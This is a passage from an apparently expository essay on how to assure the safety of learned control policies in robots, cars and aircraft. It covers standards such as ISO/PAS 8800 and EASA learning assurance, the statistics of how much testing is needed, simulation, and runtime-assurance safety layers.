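Both versions of the small network are deterministic, since the same distance always gives the same speed. People often describe learned systems as non-deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page about the working group drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree and describe the outputs of learned systems as "neither random nor unpredictable".

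The randomness in a learned policy comes mostly from training, when the algorithm starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In service, a network can also respond differently to the same input if it keeps learning, if it is designed to choose among actions at random, or if its processor adds numbers in a varying order and rounds them differently. Engineers can remove these causes by freezing the weights and controlling the arithmetic.

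The claim that a learned network is unpredictable is harder to dismiss, because no one can work out from the requirements what a frozen network will do with an image without running it. Determinism helps investigators reproduce a failure after an accident, but it doesn't help developers find the next input that will make the network fail.

### Small changes and unclear faults

When engineers change a limit in an ordinary program, they can look up which functions use it and concentrate their retesting there. A change to a network usually affects its behaviour more widely. For example, if the developers want version A to move at 1.2 metres per second instead of 1 at a distance of 3 metres, retraining might achieve this by raising w₁ from 1 to 1.1. This would also raise the speed at 10 metres from 1 to 1.9 metres per second, which the developers did not intend.

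Retraining can change every weight in a network. If the developers add recordings of residents leaning forward, the new network may handle leaning better but wheelchairs worse, so they have to repeat all their tests. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists other changes that could alter a network, including replaced data points, labelling errors and different starting weights. Engineers may also remove or round some weights to fit the network on a smaller computer, and then have to check how this affects its behaviour.

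It is also hard to decide what counts as a fault in a learned policy. If the spoiler software gives the wrong answer, a programmer can find the mistake and correct it. But if a network detects 999 of every 1,000 hands near the cup, and its developers accepted that rate before release, it is still performing as specified when it misses a hand.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting the aviation standard, classes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Safety then means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. This is a workable rule for approving a product, but a "correct" network can still injure someone, so choosing the thresholds now means judging what risk is unreasonable.

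### Replacements for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is ISO's specification for the safety of AI in production road vehicles. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it addresses undesired behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, which are outputs that are not good enough even though nothing has broken. Developers can therefore use the specification to support a claim of absence of unreasonable risk that is not limited to risk from malfunctions.

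The process starts with safety requirements for the AI element, then sets requirements for its data, and ends with an assurance argument. For the car that missed pedestrians in low sun, the limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 in glare would become a safety requirement for the learned component. The data might then have to include images with the sun at different heights and people in both dark and bright coats. The argument would have to connect the data and the test results to the claim that the car's residual risk is acceptable.

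The hard part is choosing the right list of images, because a manufacturer could collect every image on the wrong one. The specification also gives little help with particular techniques. It covers the principles of well-understood machine learning but not the details of methods such as deep neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), which refers readers to it, is an information report and contains no mandatory requirements either.

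ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report also published in 2024, helps engineers decide how far they can rely on existing functional safety standards when a system contains AI. Engineers first classify the AI by its use, which ranges from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on one. They then assign the technology to one of three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I. For class II they are not, but engineers can find other methods that supply the missing evidence. For class III, no known set of methods is enough.

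In the care home, the classification would depend on what stops the arm from hurting people. If the learned policy has to do this itself, its use falls into the most demanding category. If a separate device limits the arm's force, the policy mainly affects how often that device has to act. This distinction helps engineers focus on the parts that safety depends on. But a technical report can only inform rather than set requirements, and for a class III policy it does little beyond identifying the problem. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

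### Learning assurance

The most detailed proposal is learning assurance, from the aviation regulator EASA. EASA defines it as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, perform well on data it has not seen before (generalisation), and cope with noise and difficult conditions (robustness).

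EASA draws the process as a W, which is two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers set the requirements, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change the model's outputs. Ordinary development assurance still applies to the rest of the system. The table shows roughly what replaces the usual evidence.

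| Conventional assurance | Learning assurance |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for the code | Requirements for the data, tied to a defined ODD |
| Links between requirements and code | Links from each data set back to its sources, through every processing step |
| Coverage of the code by tests | Coverage of the operating conditions by data |
| A tester who did not write the code | Test data that played no part in training |
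| Analysis of which functions a change affects | Tests of how far the results shift when data, starting weights or inputs change |

Developers divide their data into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to compare candidate models, and a test set for the final check. If they change the model in response to a weakness found in that check, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

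To check whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into cells and counting the examples in each. Suppose the robot's developers describe a handover by six conditions, such as lighting and posture, and divide each into five ranges. That makes 15,625 cells, so 100,000 recordings would average about six per cell. With 12 conditions, there would be 244 million cells, nearly all of them empty. The method also covers only the conditions that somebody has thought to list, which might not include a dropped glove. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness requires extensive expert judgement.

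The data should also be representative, with conditions appearing as often as they will in service. This can conflict with completeness, so one set of recordings may not be able to provide both. If residents lean forward in one handover in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 recordings contains about ten examples, which may be too few to learn from. Developers can stage more examples, but the set will then no longer reflect how often residents lean forward.

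### What a generalisation bound guarantees

EASA asks applicants for a quantified generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model could perform in service than it did in development. One classical bound depends on the number of training examples, N, and on a measure of how complex the family of models is, called its VC dimension, D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

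√[(D ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

Suppose the developers train with a million images, the VC dimension is 100,000 and they want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The bound on the gap between the error rates on training and new images is then about 0.55. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training images could therefore be wrong on up to 56% of new ones without contradicting the guarantee. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

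Applicants can get a tighter bound from a large test set, whatever the size of the network. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard statistical inequality puts the error rate in service no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, again with 95% confidence. That margin is still more than 100 times the acceptable miss rate for the car in low sun (0.01%).

Both bounds also assume that the new images come from the same distribution as the data. The robot's developers might record every handover in three modern care homes, then sell the robot to another with patterned carpets and dim corridors, where neither bound would apply. Conventional safety cases are similarly limited, since they succeed only if the system operates in environments like those its designers considered, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).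 But it is harder to tell which differences matter for a learned system.

EASA therefore asks for robustness tests as well, including bad weather, inputs from outside the ODD and "adversarial" inputs, which are deliberately sought because they may cause the model to fail. Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. For example, a line of algebra shows that version A of the arm controller does not exceed 1 metre per second at any distance. For large networks, EASA considers such methods promising but limited for now to local evaluations, such as checking whether small changes to one image could alter the output.

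### What aviation accepts so far

The first networks to fit the existing rules were those that could do little damage. In 2022, Dmitriev and colleagues argued that developers could meet every DO-178C objective for a level D network, provided its weights stay fixed in operation. They proposed training the network before software development begins and treating the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, from which a programmer writes the code. Because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, developers do not have to trace or review the weights. The argument is sound, but it does not extend to level C, where those objectives apply.

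The FAA has since agreed on how a manufacturer can certify a network at this level. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a compact neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, its training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the two sides settled the method in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to resolve new certification questions case by case. Pilots can ignore the network's suggestions, so the FAA could learn what evidence to ask for without exposing passengers to much risk.

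EASA's 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The agency will initially accept supervised learning, in which people label the correct answers, only at levels below A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. It does not yet accept systems that continue learning in operation.

The planned joint standard, SAE International's ARP6983 and EUROCAE's ED-324, has similar limits. It is meant to fill gaps that the committee analysed in an earlier SAE report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Engineers would treat one or more models and their data processing as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. They would develop this unit under the new standard and the surrounding software under DO-178C. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to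 level C, and excludes information security and human factors.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on the draft standard in a ballot that closed in April 2025, and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, is due in mid-2027. Many robots learn to move this way, so the standard will initially omit one of the main methods for training them.

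EASA is also writing rules, and in November 2025 it published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August.

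For road vehicles, the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 sets no upper limit on the ASIL, whereas aviation authorities are holding learned systems below the levels at which an error could kill. A policy that drives a car without a human would fall well outside what EASA currently accepts. Aviation can wait because conventional software already flies aircraft well. Nobody has written conventional software that drives as well as a learned system, so car makers have a stronger reason to go ahead, but that does not improve the safety evidence.

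### Does evidence about data bear on harm?

The FAA worries that ARP6983 emphasizes the development process too much and the model deployed in the aircraft too little. It wants applicants to show properties of that model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and how sensitive those outputs are to input changes. The worry is reasonable, since two teams could follow the same process, document their data equally well and still produce networks that hurt people at very different rates.

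Defenders of learning assurance can reply that conventional software has the same gap, since nobody has shown how rare dangerous errors become when developers follow DO-178C or ISO 26262. Learned components are easier to assess in one respect, because developers can measure how often a network is wrong on new data. EASA wants them to feed the result back into the safety assessment.

But an error rate per image is different from a rate of harm per hour. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hand is always near the cup. The robot checks ten images a second for the hand, misses it in one image in 1,000, and can hurt someone only if it misses three times in a row. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and misses 36 times on average. If the misses are independent, three in a row will occur about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 28,000 hours.

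Suppose one unusual posture hides the hand for a full second, and a resident adopts it once every 100 hours. The dangerous run of misses then happens about 280 times as often. Yet the posture adds only ten misses to the 3,600 the network would make in those 100 hours anyway, so the measured error rate barely changes. The calculation depends on which errors occur together, and an average over a test set does not contain that information.

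The problem is harder for a learned policy because its outputs affect its later inputs. If the arm moves slightly the wrong way, the next image shows the cup from an angle that may not appear in any of the recordings, and the next movement may be worse. A fixed set of test images cannot include every position that the policy's own mistakes might lead to. Developers have to run the policy in simulation or on a real robot to see where those mistakes lead, and then assess whether the runs resemble life in the care home.

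Conventional software also has advantages that the reply leaves out. A reviewer can use the spoiler program's logic to work out how it will handle inputs that nobody has tested, and engineers have decades of service experience with software developed in this way. The reply shows that it would be unfair to demand a proven failure rate only from learned software, but not that a well-documented data set deserves the confidence engineers place in a well-reviewed program. Learning assurance could earn some of that confidence through a good service record, but under the present limits that record will come from altitude advice and similar functions, which will provide only weak evidence about a policy that steers a car.

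## How much testing would show that a learned policy's risk is acceptable?

Developers who cannot verify a policy by reading it can still run it and count how often it hurts someone, but they would have to run it for a very long time. The care-home robot's budget was 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at the limit for the public and 10⁻⁹ at the broadly acceptable level. To show by testing alone that the robot meets the first figure, its developers would need about 30 million hours without a death, and to show that it meets the second they would need about 3 billion.

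### Three divided by the rate

Suppose deaths occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The number of deaths in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no deaths is

P(0) = e^(−rT).

When rT is 3, this probability is about 5%. A robot whose true rate is r would run for 3/r hours without a death only about one time in 20, and a more dangerous robot would do so less often. A run of that length without a death therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below r.

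If one person dies during the test, the developers need to calculate the probability of at most one death, which is e^(−rT)(1 + rT). It falls to 5% when rT is about 4.7.

| Deaths in the test | Hours needed | For 10⁻⁷ per hour | For 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/r | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/r | 47 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/r | 63 million | 6.3 billion |

One robot would need over 340,000 years to run for 3 billion hours. A thousand robots working day and night could finish the 30-million-hour test in under three and a half years. If they only just met the limit, they would kill three people on average during the test.

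The test also fails most robots whose death rate is within the limit. A robot with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/r hours without a death. To have a 90% chance, its rate must be about 1/28 of the limit.

Developers have to decide in advance how many deaths the test allows. If they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test to 4.7/r hours, a robot exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. Sequential tests have stopping rules that account for repeated looks at the data. But according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a common version shortens the minimum time to pass at 99% confidence only if developers accept a chance of more than 92% that the test will fail a system better than the limit.

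ISO 21448 uses the same zero-event formula in an example, with a confidence level of only 67%. That level takes about 1.1/r of testing, whereas 99% takes 4.6/r. The standard does not require any particular level, so a manufacturer that chooses 67% instead of 99% can cut its testing by about three quarters.

### The same sum for American roads

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

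NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the current rate at 1.10, which gives almost the same answer.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles at the 2013 rate | Miles at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 272 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion |
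| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion |

The last aim takes so much driving because it requires distinguishing about 99 deaths in the test from the 124 that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure. At the 2013 rates, a developer would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that its car matches human drivers on that measure. But a car that has fewer minor crashes may still have more fatal ones, for instance if it parks well but handles motorcycles badly at night.

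Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release. The driverless taxi company Waymo has since driven about the distance in the first row, but mostly after opening its service to passengers.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula applies to one unchanged system. If the developer installed new software every six weeks, the hundred cars above would cover only about 2.5 million miles with each version, less than 1% of the distance required. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) therefore restricts its results to the period between significant updates. Developers can apply evidence from one version to the next only if they have reason to think the new version is at least as safe, which is hard to show after retraining.

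The test conditions also have to resemble those in service. In 2025, according to NHTSA, the death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The zero-death test would take about 640 million miles against Rhode Island's rate and 190 million against New Mexico's. The car's own death rate will also differ between places, so miles driven in sunny Phoenix are poor evidence of how safely it drives in Boston snow.

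Human behaviour changes as well. The national rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell. It was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). A car would have needed 217 million test miles against the 2021 rate and 294 million against the latest one. People may also adapt to the machines. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them, and residents who trust the robot may lean closer to its arm.

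Fleets violate the independence assumption more easily than any other. If a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, every car with the same software faces the same difficulty at the same time. Salako and Muhammad also calculated how an assessor's confidence changes if the assessor doubts that each result is independent of the one before. Under the least favourable assumptions, a growing run without failures first raises confidence and eventually lowers it, because an extremely long run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy.

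### Many rare hazards

When hazards are heavy-tailed, developers can measure the total risk fairly easily but struggle to reduce it. Suppose the care-home robot has 20 common hazards that each cause a dangerous movement once in 100,000 hours, and 100,000 rare hazards that each do so once in a billion hours. The common hazards then cause a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous movements per hour, and the rare ones cause 10⁻⁴.

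In a million hours of testing, the developers will see each common hazard about ten times and about 100 of the rare ones, nearly always once each. If they fix everything they have seen, the rate falls by two thirds, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to just under 10⁻⁴. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rare hazards. In a second million hours they will find about 100 more, and fixing those lowers the rate by only 0.1%. Finding half of the rare hazards would take almost 700 million hours.

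The developers can at least detect this with a rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which estimates the rate of unseen hazards as the number seen exactly once divided by the hours of testing. After the first million hours, 100 hazards have been seen exactly once, so the estimate is 100/1,000,000, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, which matches the true rate. If most of the problems in a test log appear only once, fixing them one by one will not help much, but slowing the arm could reduce the harm from thousands of hazards that nobody has identified.

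### Starting with some confidence

Developers have looked for ways to reduce the amount of driving needed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, rates ten of them. The researchers asked whether each reduction could be quantified, what might invalidate it, what was still missing before it could be used, and how much access to the system's internals it required. They call the ratings subjective. All ten approaches had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

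One approach is to take into account what engineers knew before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. It argues that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these should be given some weight.

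Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a prior, a probability for each possible value of the rate, and updating it with the test results. But the choice of prior can reduce the required testing without any added evidence. Two standard priors are both meant to represent ignorance, yet one gives the same 3.0/r hours as before and the other, Jeffreys' prior, gives 1.9/r. The Darmstadt researchers recommend the first unless engineers have an accepted method for building real knowledge into the prior.

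Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the robot's rate is no higher than some target t. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. When no failures have occurred, it assumes that a good robot has a rate of exactly t and a bad one has a rate barely above the limit r, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. If a is the initial confidence, the confidence after T hours without a death is

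a e^(−tT) / [a e^(−tT) + (1 − a) e^(−rT)].

It reaches 95% when

T = ln[19(1 − a)/a] / (r − t).

The table applies this to a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and a target of 10⁻⁸.

| Initial confidence that the robot meets the target | Hours without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers who start at 90% need about a quarter of the original 30 million hours, while those who start at 50% save nothing. Because the result depends so heavily on the starting figure, the main question is where that figure came from. With a learned policy, engineers have little past experience to base it on, and the difference between 90% and 94% is hard to justify to a skeptic. The mailing-list post also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

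### When the record leaves out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad used this method to find out how much it matters if a test log records failures but not their type. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a miss). The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one in nine billion checks.

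The missing detail has no effect as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. Salako and Muhammad then added one failure after a long run of successes and calculated how many more successes would restore the assessor's confidence to 95%.

The answer depends on what the assessor can rule out. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never misses anything and fails only by raising false alarms. If the one failure was a miss, a sceptic can argue that this monitor cannot be a good one. Confidence that it is good then drops to zero, and no number of further successes restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the sceptic cannot make this argument, because the failure may have been a false alarm. Confidence then recovers after a modest number of successes.

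If the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor must occasionally fail in both ways, recovery is possible but still slow. After 900 billion successes and one failure of known type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more successes, roughly a thousand times as many as one would estimate from the incomplete log. At ten classifications a second, one car would have to drive for nearly 32,000 years to reach that number.

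These are worst cases, and few assessors would hold the beliefs behind them. The failure rates are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not convert them into crashes per mile. They also assumed that someone had correctly judged each intervention, which can require simulating what would have happened without it. The practical advice is still sound. Developers should record the type of every failure. If they have not, they should repeat the calculation for each possible combination of types and use the lowest confidence.

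### Testing the trigger instead of the crash

Developers need less testing if they count a more frequent event that precedes the harm. For example, unnecessary emergency braking hurts people only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot stop in time and the collision is severe enough. If one in 100 unnecessary brakings ends in injury (an invented figure), a limit of one injury per 100 million kilometres becomes a limit of one unnecessary braking per million kilometres. The zero-event test then requires 3 million kilometres instead of 300 million. The care-home robot's allowance of 10⁻⁴ dangerous movements per hour came from the same kind of calculation.

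Developers can also split the dangerous behaviour itself into two rates:

rate of dangerous behaviour = rate of triggers × probability of dangerous behaviour per trigger.

This is how the car with the thermal camera got its target of 30,000 pedestrian crossings in low sun. It was allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and 3/10⁻⁴ is 30,000. If the car met such a crossing once every 5,000 kilometres on ordinary roads, it would have to drive 150 million kilometres to reach the target. A team that staged one every five minutes would finish in 2,500 hours.

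The saving depends on the trigger rate, which is itself an uncertain estimate. If the team wants 95% confidence in the product, it can split the permitted 5% error equally between the two factors and establish each with 97.5% confidence. It then needs about 37,000 crossings. Data from an earlier car may also give the wrong trigger rate, because a car that drives differently gets into different situations. The Darmstadt researchers found no established method for correcting this.

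Redundancy can reduce testing even more. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million crossings. The team can then test each sensor with 30,000 crossings instead of testing the pair with 300 million. But if the second sensor misses one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the pair's true miss rate is one in 10 million, ten times the calculated rate. Thirty thousand crossings would produce only about three misses by the first sensor, far too few to reveal this dependence.

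### Near misses

Extreme value analysis uses near misses, which are much more common than crashes, to estimate how often crashes would occur. Suppose a car comes within two seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million kilometres, within 1.5 seconds 100 times, within one second ten times and within half a second once. The count falls by a factor of ten with each half second, so extending the pattern to zero seconds suggests one collision per ten million kilometres.

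Studies cited by the Darmstadt researchers applied this method to ordinary driving and estimated collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a zero-event test would need. The estimates depended on which measure of closeness the analysts used.

The method assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. That seems reasonable for a driver who follows too closely, but less so for a learned policy that sometimes fails to detect people. A car with such a policy may pass hundreds of pedestrians safely and then hit one, with no narrowing of the margins beforehand. The problem is worse if analysts measure those margins using the car's own perception. The Cruise car in San Francisco predicted no conflict until a quarter of a second before it hit the woman, so margins calculated from its logs would have looked comfortable for most of the approach.

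### Simulation

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to turn simulated scenarios into an estimate of risk. Analysts use recorded driving to estimate how often each scenario occurs, simulate the car's response to find the probability and consequences of a crash, and add up the results:

risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × consequence).

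If another car cuts in once every two hours, one in a million cut-ins leads to a crash, and one in 100 of those crashes is fatal, then cut-ins contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

Simulation also lets analysts concentrate on dangerous conditions. If the sun is low in 2% of real driving, they can make it low in half of the simulated runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.04 to compensate. This technique, called importance sampling, works when analysts know which conditions are dangerous, but it cannot direct them to a hazard they have not thought of.

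Analysts can simulate only some scenarios, so they have to assume that the car behaves similarly in the scenarios between those they tested. This assumption is risky for a learned policy. The robot's faulty arm controller passed tests at two distances and was badly wrong between them. The Darmstadt researchers cite work showing that the behavior of driving systems does not always vary smoothly either.

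More runs do not correct an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the simulated camera handles glare better than the real one, and the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in simulation but one in 1,000 on the road. A billion simulated crossings would give a very precise estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want developers to validate the scenario databases, the sensor and vehicle models and the test equipment before anyone relies on the results. For a rare failure, that validation requires real examples of the failure, which developers lack.

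Developers commonly test new software by replaying recordings from real drives, which avoids some of the modelling. But if they replace or move a camera, the old recordings no longer show what the camera would have captured. A recording also cannot respond to the car, so if the new software brakes earlier, the cyclist in the recording rides on as before.

### What robot success rates show

Robotics researchers usually test a policy by having it attempt a task a few dozen times and reporting the share of successes. So few trials leave large uncertainty about the true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit at 83.2%, so the policy could still fail about one time in six.

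*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) is a relatively careful evaluation. The researchers ran four policies on a real robot, with 30 trials per task, and published the intervals. Their policy assembled a gear in 25 trials, or 83.3%, with an interval from 66.4% to 92.7%. The best of the others succeeded in 11, with an interval from 21.9% to 54.5%. The intervals do not overlap, so the new policy is very probably better at this task, but its failure rate may be anywhere from one in 14 to one in three.

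Many evaluations give less information. RoboArena compared policies in thousands of trials at seven institutions but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review. The review recommends about 100 real trials for each success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 per task for the same reason. According to *Physical AI*, researchers need about 356 trials of each policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, and more if the trials share a setup or an operator.

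Better statistical methods can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes sequential tests that give credit for partial success and let researchers stop as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to get a valid confidence interval from a few real trials and many simulated ones. The saving from simulation can be small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a similar method that saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

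A learned simulator can predict average success rates accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a model to generate video of what six policies would do in 90 sessions each, and a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, which makes them useful for choosing among policies. But a dangerous movement that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 90 real sessions, so the comparison could not test whether the simulator reproduces it.

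Even a large evaluation can rule out only common failures. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) used 300 trials per condition, ten times as many as the gear test. If a policy succeeded in all 300, the zero-event bound would put its failure rate below 1%. A care-home robot that hands over ten cups an hour could still fail as often as once every ten hours. To stay within 10⁻⁴ dangerous movements per hour, the robot can make at most one dangerous movement per 100,000 handovers. To show that it meets this limit, its developers would need 300,000 handovers without a dangerous movement.

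Safety trials would also have to count harmful events rather than completed tasks. A gear trial was a success if the gear sat firmly in place after the robot let go, whatever the arm had done on the way. Under that rule, a care-home robot could brush a resident's face with a hot cup, deliver it and score a success. If it stopped short because someone leaned forward, it would score a failure, even though stopping was the safe thing to do.

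## Can a separate safety layer make up for a policy that cannot be verified?

Developers who can neither verify a learned policy nor test it long enough can put a separate, simpler function between the policy and the motors. This safety layer checks each command and limits or overrides the dangerous ones. If it always keeps the machine within safe limits, a mistake by the policy may spoil a task but won't hurt anyone, so the policy needs little assurance of its own. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a learned component may still contain surprises, but the surrounding architecture ensures that they do not affect the system's safety.

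The layer would also solve the problem of testing each new version. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the layer does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. The care-home robot's developers could retrain its policy every week and keep the same layer. ISO 26262 similarly allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between a simple element built to ASIL D and a complicated one graded QM.

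### A controller, a checker and a fallback

The basic design is the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a learned policy, proposes a command. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave the set of safe states. If it is, a switch passes control to a conservative backup controller that does something simple, such as braking.

The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. A car that can brake at a metres per second squared, and is d metres from the wall, is safe only while its speed v satisfies

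v² ≤ 2ad.

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop from 18 m/s, about 40 mph. If the monitor and brakes together take half a second to respond, the car covers another 9 metres first, so the monitor has to trigger when the obstacle is 36 metres away. *Certified Control* (2021), which applies the design to driverless cars, describes a "recovery region" of states from which the backup can always keep the car safe.

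Engineers often cannot write such a formula for a more complicated machine. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre continuously and trigger it just before it would be too late. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters does this by comparing the predicted path of a fixed recovery, rolling the wings level and pulling up, with a stored map of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

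The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is good evidence that a safety layer can protect against a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. However, the system avoids ground that stays where the map shows it, while a safety layer in a care home would have to avoid people who move around.

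### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the machine operates. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers it as an alternative to assurance during design for functions that lack the evidence DO-178C requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the parts that surround such a function:

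1. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts use them.
2. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the function or the whole aircraft.
3. A switch selects which output controls the aircraft.
4. One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

Engineers have to develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to the assurance level that the unassured function would otherwise have needed. If an error in that function could destroy the aircraft, all three need level A. The design therefore applies the same rigour to a smaller program.

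Engineers must also check that, for every condition in which the function will operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Where either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone, for example, ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, before it can reach a populated area. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones in which the runtime assurance likewise ran independently of the autopilot. ASTM acknowledges that the architecture will not suit every use.

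### Changing a command as little as possible

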